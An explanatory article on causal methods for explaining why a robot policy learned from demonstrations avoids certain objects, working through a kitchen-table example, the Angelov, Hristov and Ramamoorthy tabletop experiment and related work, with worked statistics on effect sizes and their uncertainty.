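# Causal explanations of why a learned robot policy avoids certain objects, and their limits

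## What it means to explain why a robot avoids an object

A household robot can learn to carry things across a kitchen table from examples in which a person guides its arm by hand. Suppose one such robot, carrying a pepper shaker from the near corner to the far one, goes around the glasses but straight over the spoons. Nobody told it to avoid the glasses, and its software contains no reference to them. A causal explanation of the detour identifies what produces it. Researchers can look for one by changing something (the glass, its place on the table, or the examples the robot learned from) and checking whether the path changes too.

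In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) had demonstrators guide a robot arm through this errand. One type of demonstrator avoided cups but no other objects.

### Where the rule comes from

A robot's *policy* is the learned function that turns its observations into movements. A *demonstration* is a path that a person showed the robot, sometimes labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. Developers pair the sensor readings at each moment of a demonstration with the movement the person made the arm perform next. A neural network takes in the readings and outputs a movement. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the difference between that movement and the person's, until the two roughly agree. *Causal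 Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) writes the resulting policy as a function $\pi$ from the observation $X^t$ at time $t$ to the action $A^t$.

A learned policy is a long list of numbers, and "go round glasses" is at most a pattern in the behaviour they produce, not a reason the robot acts on. The person teaching the robot usually hasn't stated the rule either. Angelov and colleagues note that people often leave such preferences unspoken, and that many are habits carried over from unrelated tasks.

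Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) argue in *CIVIL* that demonstrations show a robot what to do but not why. In their example, a robot is trained to fetch a coffee cup, and in every demonstration the cup stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl, and either rule would reproduce every demonstration. When they tried existing training methods on this task, the robot could end up attending to the bowl, and it then failed to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

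Checking the policy against held-out demonstrations doesn't catch this, because the cup stands beside the bowl in those as well. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from earlier work on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two policies with identical architectures, one of which also received the car's recent positions. The policy with this extra input matched held-out human driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered only a little over half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the collision counts had a wide spread.

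### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why a robot avoids a glass may want to know which *feature* the robot's path depends on, what in the training demonstrations made the policy depend on that feature, or whether the user wants glasses avoided at all. A feature is any property of an object or scene that the policy could respond to, such as height, transparency or position.

In a simple case, one sentence answers all of these questions, so people easily confuse them. But suppose the woman who gave the demonstrations wore a loose sleeve and swung the robot's arm wide of each glass to keep the sleeve dry. The policy does respond to glasses, since its path straightens when one is removed. The training explains this response, because every demonstration that passes a glass contains the detour. But "because she wants glasses avoided" is false. She wanted to keep her sleeve dry, and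 that reason doesn't apply to the robot, which has no sleeve.

Now suppose instead that she does worry about her glasses, but they always stood along the edge of the table, and the policy learned to avoid the edge. "Because she wants the glasses safe" then explains her behavior but not the policy's, and the policy will hit a glass that somebody leaves in the middle.

De Haan and colleagues give an example from driving. A network learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking occur together in the recordings, the network can learn to brake when the light is on. Such a policy responds to the light, but the human driver braked because of a pedestrian in the road, and the braking turned on the light.

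We can find out what a policy responds to by changing the scene while keeping the policy fixed, but finding out what in its training caused that response requires changing the demonstrations and retraining. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of experiment on a real robot arm. The policy was trained on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction, and it learned to rely on the camera position. From the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction even when given the second. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, and retrained the policy. The human-assessed score for following the wrong cue fell from 0.6 to 0, and success on unfamiliar pairings of viewpoint and instruction rose from 0.2 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the pairing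 in the original data caused the habit, but it doesn't show which change removed it, because the new demonstrations changed both the variety within each set and the overlap between the two.

The training data alone do not determine which rule a policy learns, either. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in simulation on several vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. All the models learned from the same demonstrations. One small model, SmolVLA, never followed the viewpoint in place of the instruction. When the researchers rebuilt it around a different pretrained image-and-language network, PaliGemma, it made this error more than any other variant they built. "The demonstrations made it avoid the glass" is therefore usually only part of the explanation,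 because the demonstrations were consistent with two rules and something about the network favoured one.

The question about the user is the hardest to test. In principle, one can experiment on her, as de Haan and colleagues suggest, by switching the brake light on by hand and seeing that the expert driver ignores it. But nobody can show a person thousands of altered tables. Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020) make this point in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* and instead query a surrogate, a second learned model that stands in for the person. The surrogate can be wrong about her. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, write that methods for inferring what people want from their behavior do not do so consistently, and that human values vary between people, shift over time and depend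 on context. Even a complete account of the policy would not resolve these uncertainties about the user.

### The vocabulary, on one kitchen table

An *avoided object* is one whose presence makes the robot's path bend away from it. The glass is an avoided object if the path bends away from the glass when someone puts it down and straightens when someone takes it away. A *forbidden object* is an avoided object that the robot will not approach, however long the detour, within the range tested. The glass is forbidden within that range if the robot adds a metre to its path to keep clear of it, and also takes every longer detour the tester can arrange on that table.

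A *user specification* is what a given user wants respected during the task, such as "Keep the shaker away from my glasses." The user may state it in words or only imply it through the demonstrations. *Validity* is whether a path satisfies a given user specification in a given scene, so a path that passes two centimetres from a glass may be invalid for one user and valid for a housemate who doesn't care.

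A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill, without noise. The flame level is the gas level multiplied by 1 if the igniter is pressed and 0 if it isn't. How well the meat cooks is the flame level multiplied by 1 if the meat is on the grill and 0 if it isn't. With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

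For the kitchen robot, take one object near the straight line between the two corners. Let $G$ be 1 if it is a glass and 0 if it is a plate, let $E$ be 1 if it stands at the table's edge and 0 if it stands in the middle, and let $D$ be 1 if the robot makes a detour. Then

$$G := N_G, \qquad E := f_E(G, N_E), \qquad D := f_D(G, E, N_D).$$

The $N$ terms are noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. The function $f_E$ represents the household's habit of putting glasses near the edge. The function $f_D$ is the policy, which is unknown. It might be $D = G$ or $D = E$, with occasional errors in either case.

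An *intervention*, written $do(X := x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a chosen value $x$ and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the grill example, if someone forces the flame down to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays at 3. In the kitchen table example, $do(E := 0)$ means that someone puts the object in the middle, whatever the object is. The equation for $E$ no longer applies, and the other two equations are unchanged.

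Because of where this household keeps its glasses, observing an object in the middle of the table is evidence that it is a plate. But if we intervene by putting an object there ourselves, its position is not evidence of what it is.

A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened in one particular run had something been different. For example, if the robot went around a glass, a counterfactual might be that it would have gone straight in that run had the glass been in the cupboard. This can be false even if glasses cause most of the robot's detours, because glare from a window might have made it swerve anyway in that run.

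The last two terms concern the training data. *Confounded features* are features that occurred together in training, so the data cannot be used to tell which one mattered. For this robot, being a glass and standing at the edge are confounded. An object's own features, such as height and transparency, can also be confounded with each other. Larger models still have this problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) find that such policies rely on visual cues that merely accompany the task. *Support* is the range of objects and scenes that the training data covers. The kitchen robot's support includes tumblers along the edge but not a glass teapot on a hot plate.

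### Why watching the robot is not enough

Suppose the owner logs 200 runs, each with one object near the robot's straight path. The numbers are invented.

| Object | Where it stands | Runs | Detours | "Avoids glasses" predicts | "Avoids the edge" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Edge | 96 | 93 | Detour | Detour |
| Glass | Middle | 4 | 2 | Detour | No detour |
| Plate | Edge | 4 | 2 | No detour | Detour |
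| Plate | Middle | 96 | 3 | No detour | No detour |

These runs don't show whether the robot avoids glasses or avoids objects at the edge. It went round 95 of the 100 glasses and 5 of the 100 plates, but it also went round 95 of the 100 objects at the edge and 5 of the 100 in the middle. The rules "avoids glasses" and "avoids the edge" each predict 190 of the 200 runs correctly. They make different predictions for only eight runs, and each is right about four of them.

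The tie arises because being a glass and standing at the edge are correlated in these runs. If they were independent, the share of runs with a glass at the edge would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it is 96/200, or 0.48. Xing and colleagues define a policy as at risk of learning the wrong cue when the relevant and irrelevant factors are dependent in the training data, $p(u,v) \neq p(u)\,p(v)$. If the demonstrations came from the same kitchen, this correlation kept the training from favouring one rule, and it now keeps the owner from seeing which rule the policy learned.

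Observing more runs helps less than one might expect, because only about one run in twenty-five is informative, and those runs are unusual in other ways. For example, someone may have left a glass in the middle because the table was crowded, and the crowding, rather than the glass, may have changed the robot's path.

The owner therefore starts placing the objects herself. She makes a deck of 80 cards, twenty for each row above, and shuffles it. Before every run, she draws the top card and puts the object listed on it in the listed position, so where a glass stands no longer depends on anything about the household. Suppose the robot makes a detour for 19 of 20 glasses at the edge, 2 of 20 glasses in the middle, 19 of 20 plates at the edge and 1 of 20 plates in the middle. The detour rate is then 52.5% for glasses and 50% for plates. The difference between them was 90 percentage points in the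 log and is now 2.5, so the policy turns out to respond to the edge. If the robot had instead made 19 detours for glasses in the middle and 1 for plates at the edge, the policy would have been responding to the glass. Detours only for glasses at the edge would suggest that the policy needs both.

Gerigk and colleagues cross their test scenes on the same principle. They train on task A with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B, then test task A with viewpoint B and task B with viewpoint A. This is practical with robots because the operator can usually arrange the scene before the robot starts to move. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) base a method on this control over the starting scene. The method doesn't require querying the expert again, but they tested it only on two simple control problems.

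Two features make four combinations, and testing them in eighty runs takes an afternoon. Objects on a real table differ in more features, including height, transparency, colour, contents, distance from the edge and which objects are next to them. De Haan and colleagues count $2^n$ possible sets of causes for $n$ features. Ten features give 1,024 candidate explanations of a single detour, so someone has to decide which variables to include in the model before the experiment begins.

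## Building the causal model

To build a causal model of the kitchen robot, a researcher has to choose the variables, draw arrows showing which variables directly affect which, pick an outcome to explain, and find a way to get the new outcome when a variable changes. Angelov and colleagues made these choices in 2019 for the robot with the pepper shaker and published a longer version of the work in 2020. Their networks are tiny by today's standards, so it is fairly easy to see what each part does.

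### The tabletop experiment

The researchers scattered cutlery, plates, bowls and glasses at random over a table and photographed it from above. A demonstrator then guided the arm from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. Each demonstrator played one of three types of user. The careful user tried to stay away from every object, the normal user avoided only cups, and the aggressive user avoided nothing and took the shortest path.

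Demonstrators also made paths that broke their type's rule. Each path has a label $v$, which is 1 if the path is valid for that type and 0 if it isn't. For each type, the training data contain 200 labelled paths, 10 in each of 20 scenes.

Two features of this design make the problem easier than it would be in a home. Because the demonstrators played assigned roles, the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could check the explanation against it. They also had examples of unacceptable paths, which an owner who only shows the robot what she wants would not normally record. Random placement also helps because it keeps the glasses from always standing at the edge, although some coincidences could remain in only twenty scenes.

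A photograph of 100 × 100 pixels with three colour values each is 30,000 numbers. A neural network called an encoder compresses these to a code of 15 numbers, $z_I$.

The path shrinks even more. All the demonstrations stayed at one height above the table, so each point on a path has only two coordinates. The researchers then described the whole path as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that a few points determine. Here the points are the start $p_{init}$, the end $p_f$ and one control point $z_\theta$ that pulls the curve towards itself:

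$$p(t) = (1-t)^2\,p_{init} + 2t(1-t)\,z_\theta + t^2\,p_f, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Suppose the start and end corners are at (0, 0) and (100, 100), in centimetres, and the control point is at (20, 80). At $t = 0.5$, the robot's position is a quarter of the start plus half the control point plus a quarter of the end, which is (35, 65). A straight path would pass through the middle of the table at (50, 50), about 21 cm away. Since the start and end never change, the control point's two coordinates specify the path.

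This saves a lot of data, but it limits what the model can represent. A curve with one control point bends to only one side, so it can't pass to the left of one glass and then to the right of the next. Because height isn't a variable, the model also can't represent a user who would be happy for the robot to carry the shaker well above her glasses.

### Training the classifier

The 15 numbers for the scene and the two for the path go into a classifier, a small network with three layers, which outputs a number $C(z)$ between 0 and 1. This is the predicted probability that the path is valid for the given type of user. Angelov and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier together, along with a decoder that tries to rebuild the photograph from its code. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

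$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z_I \mid I)}\big[\log p(I \mid z_I)\big] + \beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z_I \mid I)\,\|\,p(z_I)\big) - \gamma\,\big[v\log C(z) + (1-v)\log(1-C(z))\big].$$

The $\alpha$ term is the reconstruction error. It is large when the decoder can't recover the photograph $I$ from the code, so it penalizes the encoder for throwing away parts of the scene.

For each photograph, the encoder produces a probability distribution $q$ over codes rather than a single code. The $\beta$ term measures how far $q$ is from a standard normal distribution with independent components. For example, if one of the 15 numbers in the code has a standard deviation of 1 but a mean of 2 instead of 0, it adds 2 to the term. The researchers wanted each number to track one property of the scene, such as the horizontal position of an object, which the term encourages but doesn't guarantee.

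The $\gamma$ term penalises wrong predictions of validity. For a valid path, the penalty is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ if the classifier outputs 0.9 and about 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. Training also uses this error to adjust the encoder, so the researchers expected the code to keep the details that matter for validity. They chose the three weights by trial so that no term dominated the others.

The model correctly predicted whether unseen paths were valid 72% of the time when trained on one path per scene, and 99% of the time when trained on nine. These are averages over ten random redraws of the training data. The middle half of results fell between 67.3% and 77.5% for one path and between 97.8% and 99.8% for nine. The reconstruction and code-shaping terms helped most when paths were scarce, and all versions approached perfect accuracy as paths were added. A comparison method that inferred a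 numerical reward for each point along the path needed much more data.

The 99% figure shows that the classifier reproduces the labels, but not which properties of the scene produce its answers. A policy's match with held-out demonstrations has the same limitation.

### Which variables to include

The 15-number code is a variable in the model, but telling the robot's owner that one of those numbers rose wouldn't explain anything, so Angelov and colleagues ask about objects instead. They add a picture of a glass to the photograph, pass the altered photograph through the encoder, and check whether the classifier's output changes. This requires a fixed list of object types, and they assume an object detector that recognises everything on the list.

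An explanation can only mention the variables included in the causal model. If these are "glass", "plate", "bowl" and "cutlery", the explanation might be that a user avoids glasses when she actually avoids anything tall enough to tip over. Both explanations fit how she treats glasses, but only the second implies that she would also avoid a tall vase.

*Why Did I Fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) used a finer list of variables for a related problem, explaining why a robot fails to drop a ball into a container. The variables were the container's kind (glass, plate or bowl), height, size, curvature and colour, the ball's horizontal offset in two directions, and whether the ball ended up inside. In the model learned from simulated trials, the chance of success was 69% for bowls, 59% for plates and 25% for glasses. The kind of container affected success only through height and size, and colour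 and curvature had no effect. Although it is true that glasses are difficult, an explanation in terms of height and size can also be applied to containers other than these three kinds.

Each feature in the model also has to vary separately from the others in the data. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro scaled each container equally in all directions, so making a glass taller also made it wider. Their data therefore can't show what happens with a tall, narrow glass, even though the model includes both height and size.

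### Which arrows to draw

The variables in the tabletop model are the scene code $Z_I$, the path $Z_\theta$, the user type $S$ and the validity $V$. The formula that Angelov and colleagues print for the direct causes, or parents, of a variable is

$$\mathbf{PA}_j = \{X_1, \dots, X_n\} \setminus \{X_j\},$$

which makes every variable a parent of every other. With four variables, that is twelve arrows, including one from the scene to validity and another back from validity to the scene. Taken literally, whether a path was acceptable would help determine what was on the table. A cyclic model like this also gives no order in which to calculate the variables.

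The diagrams in the same paper show a sensible model, with arrows into validity from the scene, the path and the user type, and none coming back. Written as equations in the notation of the kitchen example, it is

$$Z_I := f_I(O_1, \dots, O_K, N_I), \qquad Z_\theta := N_\theta, \qquad S := N_S, \qquad V := f_V(Z_I, Z_\theta, S, N_V),$$

where $O_1, \dots, O_K$ are the objects on the table. The classifier plays the part of $f_V$.

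This model has no arrow from the scene to the path. That would be wrong for the demonstrations, since the demonstrators looked at the table before they moved the arm. It is right for the experiments on the model, in which the researchers supply randomly chosen paths themselves and ask which ones are valid. But it means that the model describes which paths a user would accept, and not how a robot comes to take one. To explain a robot's detour we need another equation, for the policy $\pi$:

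$$Z_\theta := \pi(Z_I, N_\theta).$$

Placing a glass on the table can now change both the path the robot takes and whether a given path is valid. We need to measure the first effect to learn what the robot responds to, and the second to learn what the user cares about.

The intervention $do(S := s)$ sounds as if it changes a person's character, but it amounts to something much more modest. The researchers keep the scenes and paths the same and use the classifier for a different type of user. They conclude that the user type affects validity if

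$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_V^{\mathfrak{C}\mid X=x}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[P_V^{\mathfrak{C}\mid X=x;\,do(S:=s)}\big],$$

where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the causal model, $x$ is what they observed, and each side is the average predicted validity. Suppose that there are 50 possible paths across one table, and that the careful user's classifier accepts 15 of them while the normal user's accepts 35. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the arrow from $S$ to $V$ stays in the model. This is a weak test, because training on labels from different rules should produce different classifiers. If the averages were equal, though, that would be a warning that training had missed the difference between the users, or that the two classifiers accepted different paths in equal numbers.

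Angelov and colleagues drew their arrows by hand, while Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned most of theirs from data. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's algorithm tests whether two variables are still statistically related when others are held fixed, and removes the link if they aren't. It found four links among a container's kind, height, size and curvature but couldn't determine their directions. For example, glasses tend to be tall, but the data fit an arrow in either direction between kind and height. The researchers had to choose the directions using what they knew about containers.

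The direction of the arrows from the scene to the robot's path is less of a problem, because the objects are on the table before the robot moves. But the researcher doesn't know which of these arrows exist.

### Which outcome to explain

Angelov and colleagues chose validity, averaged over many candidate paths, as the outcome. This suits their question because adding an object that a user wants avoided makes some acceptable paths unacceptable, which lowers the average. But the average also depends on which candidate paths the researcher tries. If few of them pass near the new object, the average will barely change, however much the user wants it avoided.

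A natural outcome for the robot's own behaviour is whether it makes a detour, which is the variable $D$ in the kitchen example. A yes-or-no outcome needs a threshold, and the threshold can hide an effect. Suppose a researcher counts a detour only when the robot passes at least 10 cm from the object's position. The robot passes 4 cm from that position when it is empty and 9 cm from it when a glass is there. The glass has shifted the path by 5 cm, but $D$ is 0 in both cases, so the glass appears to have no effect. Recording the distance would avoid this, and the researcher could still apply a threshold afterwards.

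In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's causal model, the outcome is whether the action succeeded. This differs from whether the robot avoided an object, since a robot can avoid a glass it would have passed safely, or fail to avoid one and knock it over.

### What will answer the queries

After choosing the variables, arrows and outcome, the researcher still has to find out what happens when one of the variables changes. For a learned policy, the most direct way is to give the policy an altered camera image and record the movement it outputs. Because this tests the policy itself, no second model can introduce an error. However, each movement changes what the camera sees next, so editing one image shows only the next movement. Finding the whole path requires running the policy on a real or simulated table.

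A simulator makes large experiments practical. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated 800,000 ball drops, using 400 virtual tables in parallel, and 20,000 attempts to stack one cube on another. They compared the success probabilities in the learned model with those of real robots. By their measure, based on the difference between the two probabilities, the match was 72% for dropping balls and about 70% for stacking cubes (71% on one robot and 69% on another). The largest mismatch in the ball task was for the plate, and they suggest that the real plate may not have been as flat as the simulated one.

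For questions about avoidance, how the simulated scene looks may matter more than its physics. A policy that takes camera images might avoid real glasses but not simulated ones if the simulator renders transparent objects badly. The experiment's findings would then hold in the simulator but not in the kitchen.

The remaining option is to replace the demonstrators with a surrogate. The tabletop experiment uses the classifier for this, on the assumption that it has captured what the demonstrators would accept.

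High average accuracy alone doesn't justify this assumption. Suppose a surrogate is right about 990 of 1,000 candidate paths, and only 40 of the 1,000 pass close to a glass. If all ten errors are among those 40, the surrogate is 99% accurate overall but wrong about a quarter of the relevant paths. A researcher should therefore check its accuracy on those paths separately.

Other researchers use surrogate models in place of the robot's decision-making. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, warn that a surrogate without explicit causal relationships may attribute a decision to a variable that is merely correlated with the true cause, or generate situations that couldn't occur.

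Angelov and colleagues also use the classifier from the tabletop experiment to choose the robot's path. They start with a proposed path and calculate how the predicted validity would change if the control point moved slightly. They then move the point in the direction that increases validity, and repeat. A humanoid robot, the PR2, could carry out the resulting paths. When a robot's paths are chosen this way, examining the classifier means examining part of the robot's control system.

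This may not hold for a policy that copies demonstrations directly. A validity classifier trained on the same demonstrations might have learned a different rule from the policy, so the researcher would still have to test the policy itself.

### Models that start from other knowledge

The tabletop model assumes very little about how the robot makes decisions. Other researchers have started with more knowledge, such as a list of the robot's possible actions or the program that controls it, and this can replace some of the learning.

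Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, explain the actions of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their action influence models, each arrow is labelled with an action. One of their agents plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. In its model, the number of military units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains new units. The researchers draw all the arrows by hand and fit the equations to the agent's experience as it learns. An explanation follows the arrows from an action to the rewards it helps obtain. For example, the explanation for building a supply depot is that more depots help the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

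To check the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict each agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker's actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a short list, and the researchers say their model can't handle these accurately. A robot arm's actions are usually continuous too, so it presents the same problem. The method also needs rewards at the end of its chain of arrows, and a policy trained by copying demonstrations has none. Where the method does apply, it explains a detour by what the detour achieves, such as keeping a glass upright, which may not be what triggered it.

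*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) models the calculation that produces the policy. It covers planners that use a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each transition between states, and the reward for each transition. With this causal model, one can ask whether an action depended on a feature of the current state, a reward, a transition probability or the value of a future state.

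Nashed and colleagues' equations are exact for features of the current state and don't alter the policy. The kitchen example with one object has only four states (glass or plate, edge or middle), so we can write down what the policy does in each. If it makes a detour for both objects at the edge and for neither in the middle, we can conclude without statistics that changing the position changes the action and changing the object doesn't. A policy that takes camera images has too many states for this, unless someone first reduces the scene to a few variables and checks that they capture everything the policy responds to. Nashed and colleagues' questions about rewards and transitions don't apply to a copied policy, because it never used rewards or transitions in its calculations.

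Love and colleagues take most of their causal graph from the robot's control program. Their robots use behaviour trees, whose branches set the order of steps and whose leaves check conditions or carry out actions. A "sequence" branch runs its next step only if the previous one succeeded, so the graph gets an arrow from the success of one step to the running of the next, without any data. People still have to specify which variables each leaf reads and changes, and how the variables in the robot's surroundings affect each other. They don't have to know the function inside a leaf, because the method can run the leaf with different inputs and record the result.

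Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable in a simulation and checking whether the explanations included it. The explanations included the variable in all 883 comparisons where the change affected the robot's behaviour. But the causal model matched the simulation in these tests, so the result shows that the method works when the model's arrows are right. They also find that if an arrow is missing, causes that act through it can drop out of the explanations, and nothing in the output would alert the user. The method also assumes that the same inputs always give the same result, which isn't true of a policy that chooses its movements partly at random.

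| Model | Known or supplied in advance | Learned | When it suits a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelov and colleagues | Arrows into validity, object kinds | Scene code, validity classifier | The question is what the user accepts, or the classifier chooses the path |
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro | Variables, direction of some arrows | Other arrows, probabilities | A simulator can run the policy and vary each feature separately |
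| Madumal and colleagues | All arrows, with an action on each | Equations | The policy learned from rewards and has a short list of actions |
| Nashed and colleagues | Arrows and equations, from the decision problem | Nothing further | A few discrete variables describe the scene |
| Love and colleagues | Arrows, from the program and from people | Nothing further | The policy is one step in a larger program |

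A behaviour tree could contain a learned policy as a single leaf. Suppose the kitchen robot's program checks that the shaker is in the gripper and then runs the learned policy to carry it across the table. The tree can explain why the robot started moving, or why it would have stayed still if the gripper had been empty. But the only direct cause it gives for the detour is the whole camera image. To find out whether the glass matters, the researcher has to split the image into objects and features and test the policy on altered scenes.

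## Measuring which objects and instructions change the robot's behaviour

A researcher can test whether glasses affect the robot's behaviour by adding a glass to many different scenes and averaging the resulting changes. The average doesn't explain why the robot took any particular detour, but it depends less on where a glass happened to stand than the result of a single test would.

### How to measure an average effect

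The researcher starts with a collection of scenes and some candidate paths across each table. She records which paths are valid for the user she is studying and averages the results. Then she adds one object to every scene, changes nothing else, records the validity of the same paths again and compares the two averages. She can also remove an object instead of adding one. If she is studying a robot's policy rather than a user, she lets the policy choose the path and records how close it comes to the object's position.

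Angelov and colleagues follow these steps with their trained classifier answering for the user. If $I$ is the photograph and $o$ is the object that they paste in at a random position, the new photograph is $I_{new} = I \cup o$ and its scene code is $z_{new}$. By their definition, the object has a causal effect on validity if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_V^{\mathfrak{C}\mid X=x}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[P_V^{\mathfrak{C}\mid X=x;\,do(Z_I:=z_{new})}\big].$$

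The left side is the average predicted validity in the original scenes, and the right side is the average after adding the object. The size of the effect is the right side minus the left.

Suppose ten candidate paths cross a table and the normal user's classifier accepts six of them. After the researcher pastes a glass near the middle, it accepts only four, so mean validity falls from 0.6 to 0.4. In another scene, the researcher pastes the glass in a corner that no path goes near, and validity stays at 0.6. The average effect over the two scenes is −0.1.

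Pasting anything into a photograph changes its code a little, so the two averages are rarely exactly equal. The inequality alone is therefore too easy to satisfy. We also need to know how large the difference is and whether it would appear in another sample of scenes and paths.

### The tabletop results

The table gives the mean probability, according to the classifier, that a random path is valid for each type of user.

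| User type | No added object | Glass added | Cutlery added | Plate added | Bowl added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Aggressive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the normal user, adding a glass lowers validity by 0.14, while adding any of the other three kinds of object changes it by at most 0.01. Angelov and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned the rule "look out for glass-like objects". For the careful user, adding any kind of object lowers validity, and they interpret this as a rule to steer away from anything on the table.

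The best evidence for these readings is that all twelve effects in the table fit the roles the researchers had assigned. The normal user's row also contains a control. The bowl, plate and cutlery do not lower validity there, which suggests that pasting a picture into a photograph is not enough by itself to lower it. The careful user's row has no such control, because every object lowers validity there. A researcher could add one by pasting in something that isn't an object, such as a patch of tablecloth in a slightly different shade.

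Comparisons between users need to account for how many paths each accepted to begin with. A glass lowers validity by 0.14 for the normal user and 0.13 for the careful user, but the careful user started with fewer acceptable paths. The glass therefore rules out 23% (0.14/0.62) of the normal user's acceptable paths and 30% (0.13/0.43) of the careful user's.

### How certain the drop is

Angelov and colleagues call some of these changes significant, but they name no statistical test and give no intervals. How convincing a drop of 0.14 is depends on how many paths are behind it. If each path is simply valid or invalid, and the researcher draws $n$ independent paths for each condition, the standard error of the difference is

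$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.48 \times 0.52}{n}} \approx \frac{0.70}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 paths per condition, the standard error is 0.07 and the drop is about 2 standard errors, so its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.28. With 1,000 paths per condition, the standard error is 0.022 and the drop is about 6 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

The claim that plates don't matter also needs a large sample. With 100 paths per condition, the 95% interval for the plate's effect would run from about −0.12 to +0.14, so a plate might matter nearly as much as a glass. With 1,000 paths per condition, the interval would narrow to about −0.03 to +0.05.

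Testing the same paths before and after adding the glass makes the comparison more precise. If the glass makes 14 of 100 paths invalid and makes no invalid path valid, the standard error is 0.035 instead of 0.07, and the drop of 0.14 is about 4 standard errors.

But paths in the same scene aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 paths consist of 50 in each of 20 scenes. The 50 paths in a scene share one table and one glass, so they tend to change together. With a correlation of 0.1 between paths in the same scene, 1,000 paths carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The drop is then about 2.6 standard errors rather than 6, ignoring the gain from testing the same paths twice. Adding scenes would help much more than adding paths to existing scenes.

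The rows for the careful and normal users contain eight effects. Even if no object mattered, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. That would be a reason to doubt an isolated surprising effect, but the table contains none, since the pattern matches the roles that the researchers fixed in advance.

Finally, each number describes one user's classifier and could change if that classifier were retrained on different paths. Angelov and colleagues trained ten versions of the model to measure accuracy, and repeating the object test on those versions would show how much the 0.14 varies.

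### What "glass-like" adds

The experiment supports a rule about glasses, but not about "glass-like" objects, a wider group that shares some feature with glasses. Testing four kinds of object can't show which feature that is. The photographs show the objects from directly above, where height is hardly visible, so the classifier may be responding to a small round rim or to the way glass reflects light.

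The researcher could check whether shape or material matters more by pasting in a steel tumbler and a shallow glass dish. If validity fell for the tumbler but not for the dish, shape would seem to matter more. Until someone runs a test like this, "avoids glasses of the kind in the training photographs" is a safer description than "avoids glass-like objects".

Size can also distort the comparison between objects. For the careful user, a bowl lowers validity to 0.27 and cutlery only to 0.31, but this needn't mean that careful people mind bowls more. A bowl covers more of the table than a fork, so more paths pass near it. For a fairer comparison, the researcher could take only the paths that pass within, say, 5 cm of the new object's edge and measure the share that the classifier rejects.

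An average over random positions doesn't show where the object matters. Suppose a glass in the middle third of the table lowers validity by 0.40 and a glass anywhere else lowers it by 0.01. The average drop is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.01) = 0.14$, the same as in the results table, although hardly any glass lowers validity by 0.14. The two separate numbers would be more useful to someone deciding where to leave a glass.

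A pasted object can also hide one that was already there. If a plate covers a glass, more paths should become acceptable to the normal user. This might explain why validity rose from 0.62 to 0.63 with the plate, but a change that small could just as well be due to chance or rounding.

### The ceiling, and why nothing was taken away

The aggressive user's row shows no effects, but the classifier already accepts every path, so mean validity could only stay at 1.00 or fall. A classifier that answered "valid" whatever the photograph showed would produce the same row. This user was also supposed to take the shortest path. If roundabout paths broke that rule, some random paths should have been invalid, so the mean of 1.00 suggests that the classifier missed this requirement.

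Angelov and colleagues added objects but did not remove any, because they had no way to remove one realistically from a photograph. Later researchers have done so for driving scenes. Adding a glass shows the effect of one more glass on a table that may already have several. An owner who asks whether a particular glass matters wants to know what would happen without it, and removing a glass can have a different effect from adding one.

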